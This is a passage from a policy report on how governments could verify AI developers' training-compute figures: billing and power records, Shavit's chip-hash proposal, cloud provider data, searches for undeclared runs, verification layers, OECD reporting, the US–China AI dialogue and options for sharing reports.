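The report therefore implies a utilisation of 35%, which is normal. If the firm had reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same bill, utilisation would be 16%, and an official should ask why it paid for so much unused capacity. But a report of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, implies 32%, which is also normal. Officials can therefore use billing records to detect a large understatement, but not to determine which side of a threshold a borderline run is on.

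Electricity use provides a rougher check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the run needs 5.6 megawatts, or about 12 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. A meter reading of half that would suggest the chips were idle much of the time. However, the run would account for only about 3% of the power at a site the size of Huawei's in Horinger, so the operator would have to meter each customer separately. Ansari adds that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

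Training logs are much more precise. They record how many steps the run took and how many tokens the model processed in each, so anyone who also knows the number of active parameters can calculate the compute. But the developer writes the logs, so an inspector needs some way to tell whether they are genuine.

### Shavit's proposal

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a solution that builds on an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. In proof-of-learning, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters during training and records which data it used between copies. A checker can then start from one saved copy, repeat the training that followed, and see whether the result matches the next copy.

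Shavit adds a record that the developer doesn't control. As Ansari describes the proposal, it works roughly as follows:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves the parameters the chip is working on and calculates a hash of them, a short code that changes if anything in the data changes.
2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors later choose a sample of chips and collect their hashes.
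4. The developer supplies its training records, and the inspectors check that the hashes fit them.

A hash that matches none of the declared runs would point to an undeclared one. Repeating the training requires data and parameters that the developer won't want to hand over. Shavit therefore suggests using a neutral group of computers that both sides trust. He considered zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but found them too slow for models of this size.

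Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a site has 35,000 chips, and an undeclared run used 2,000 of them. If inspectors pick 50 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part is:

1 − (1 − 2,000 ÷ 35,000)^50 ≈ 95%

The same 50 chips would be enough for a site ten times larger if the run used the same share of the site. Repeating the training takes more effort, since redoing 1% of the example run would occupy 100 H100s for about 36 days.

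No working version of the whole system exists, and Shavit left the design of secure and efficient checking procedures to future work. The calculation also assumes that the chips' own records are accurate. Even a perfect count of operations wouldn't show which ones count under the law. Under EU guidelines, an inspector would have to separate a teacher model's training, which doesn't count towards the threshold, from the generation of private synthetic data, which does.

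### What a compute provider can see

Cloud companies already have some of the most useful evidence in their records. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and others, examines what these companies know about their customers' work, and Ansari relies heavily on the paper.

| The provider can normally see | The provider can't see without examining the customer's code or data |
|---|---|
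| type and number of chips | number of parameters |
| chip-hours | number and content of training tokens |
| how the chips are connected | whether the run continues an older model |
| power use and network traffic | what the finished model can do |

The provider also has no record of what the same customer did on another company's machines, or on its own.

These records often show what kind of work a customer is doing, because training produces recognisable patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most alerts could be wrong if few customers are training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, 20 of them are training models, and the software is right 95% of the time about both groups. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters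 of its alerts would be wrong. A regulator could avoid most of these false alerts by looking only at the few customers who rent enough chips for a run above the threshold.

Accuracy would probably fall if customers tried to disguise their work, but nobody has tested by how much. It also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. A regulator could add up the chip-hours from different providers, but only if all of them reported to it or to governments that shared their records with it.

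Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold, which they could do without knowing what the customer is computing. With a threshold of 5.6 million H100-hours, the example firm would trigger a warning at the halfway point after 29 days and reach the threshold after 58, a month before training ended.

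The biggest gap is that some developers provide their own compute. Google trains Gemini on chips it owns, and xAI has built its own data centres, so an official has no outside provider's bill to compare with the developer's report. The official would have to get evidence from chip suppliers, the electricity company or the developer's staff.

### Looking for runs that nobody reported

A developer can report one run accurately and omit another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate checking declared uses of compute from searching for undeclared ones. They divide the search into accounting for all computing at known data centres and ensuring that there are no hidden data centres or large collections of chips.

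To account for a known site's computing, the operator would divide its available chip-hours among training, answering users, other work and idle time, with evidence for each. A site with 35,000 H100s has 75.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 50% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP training run would use only about 7% of those chip-hours, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to rule one out. A 10^26 FLOP run would use about three-quarters of them and would be very hard to hide.

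The same method would not work for a whole country, because estimates of national computing capacity differ too much. China's official total exceeds ChinaTalk's estimate by enough chips to complete about 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors would have to check each site separately, so they would need a list of sites.

Chip sales records could help build such a list, but they show the first buyer better than the final location. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A registry that tracked each chip from factory to scrapyard would be better. Software could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a nearby server, since no signal travels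 faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. The system would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

Engineers, data-centre staff and managers involved in a large training run may know what the records leave out, and any of them could tell an authority. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The EU has already opened a whistleblower channel.

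### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six layers of verification:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Each layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own, so that the system still works if one fails. The two layers of external devices could be added to some existing chips. Satellite images and public information are supplementary because they are less robust. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would include the example run but exclude small laboratories.

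The six layers are a plan for the future. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until much more research is done, but that the three that rely on people could offer some assurance fairly soon. Their study is a working paper without formal peer review, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Heim co-wrote both this study and the cloud paper, so the two aren't fully independent.

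Ansari's April 2026 ratings point to the same conclusion. Ansari rates a method "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "needs R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | What it helps to check | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's billing and technical records | size of a reported run; unreported runs on rented chips | deployable now |
| Software that recognises training | unreported runs | deployable now if customers cooperate |
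| Electricity monitoring | whether large clusters are running | deployable now for rough detection |
| Trade data | where chips went | deployable now |
| Physical inspection | chips and records at a known site | deployable now |
| Identity checks on customers | who is behind a run | near-term |
| Chip registry | missing chips | near-term |
| Location checks by software | missing chips | near-term |
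| Training records that inspectors can replay | size of a reported run | needs R&D |
| Chips that certify what they computed | size and content of a run | needs R&D |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips | size of a reported run | needs R&D |

Ansari based the ratings on published work, without testing the methods, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of the ratings are for versions of the methods that would withstand deliberate tampering. For instance, Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks they offer little protection against an owner who wants to deceive an inspector.

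Ansari cites an estimate that better counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the counters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, advanced chip production may spread beyond the few companies that governments could now require to include the counters.

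The methods that already work are probably enough for a government checking companies in its own territory. It can demand the bill, visit the site and punish anyone who lies. Checking a rival state is much harder, because that state may control the data centre, the electricity company and the staff. Ansari argues that equipment used there should be designed to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no equipment can prevent all tampering by a state.

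### Voluntary reports and joint tests

International arrangements so far deal with risk management, testing and incidents more than compute. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through their Hiroshima process. Companies that choose to take part answer a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

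Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. No large Chinese developer took part. The questions cover how a company identifies and manages risks, protects its systems, organises its internal oversight and labels AI-made content, but not how much compute it uses for training.

The OECD could easily add a question about compute, but the companies with the largest models already withhold that figure from the public and would probably leave the answer blank. The OECD could instead collect the figure in a confidential annex for governments. It would still have no power to require answers or to check them against a provider's records.

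National AI safety institutes cooperate more closely. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched an international network of them. Members have tested the same models in parallel and compared results. They found that small differences in set-up can change a model's score, which is a good reason to agree on methods before exchanging conclusions. The British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024.

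This cooperation helps a small country rely on a larger one's test results, but it doesn't provide a list of training runs, because the institutes generally see only the models that developers give them. Among the network's members, only the EU requires developers to report the compute figure itself, and the Commission can't freely share companies' trade secrets with the others.

### The US–China dialogue

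The United States and China host nearly all the largest known training runs, so an exchange between them would matter most. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Chinese state agency Xinhua's announcement, *Urgent* (2026), and the White House account in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

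On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

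Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this, so there is no agreed text to check either side's conduct against. The two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place and what it had achieved.

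Neither the United States nor China has announced any measure that covers training runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents may cover some of these cases. In the United States, the main reporting requirement in force is California's, under which reports go to a state office.

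An exchange about compute would have even less to draw on, because the US federal government doesn't collect compute reports and China's register lists public services. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed that developers must estimate a model's training compute, each government would at least have a figure it could later choose to share.

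### Sharing part of a report

The details that make a report easy to check, such as the location of a run and the company that supplies the chips, would also be useful to spies. Governments can reduce the risk of espionage by sharing less detail.

| What a government shares | What the other government learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| only that a run crossed a threshold | a large run exists | the run could be just above the line or fifty times larger |
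| a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | approximate size | uncertain for runs near the edge of a range |
| the national total for a quarter | overall scale of training | hides the number of runs and may expose a single developer |
| the full report | everything the first government knows | a leak would do the most damage |

A national total can reveal a lot about individual figures even when a country has more than one developer. If three runs use 1.1 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest makes up 95% of the total. If a country has only two developers, either could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Reporting a range for each run, without naming the developer, would usually give another government more information while revealing less about exact figures.

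None of these options verifies the information, but when a run crosses a border, two governments could check each other's information without exchanging files. In the example, under the reporting duties proposed earlier, the developer tells country A about its run and the data-centre operator tells country B about its customer. B could ask A whether the firm has declared a run of at least 10^25 FLOP between April and June. If A says no, both governments would know to ask the firm what it used 8.7 million chip-hours for. A false report would then go undetected only if the developer and the operator gave matching false accounts, which is less likely when they are separate companies.

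If a training run stays inside one country, the other government has no records of its own to compare with the report. The first government could still give it a hash of the full report, made with a random number so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. If a dispute or serious incident arose later, the first government could share the report and the random number, and the other could confirm that the report hadn't changed since the hash was made. This would discourage officials from rewriting reports, but it wouldn't detect a figure that was already false when the developer filed it.
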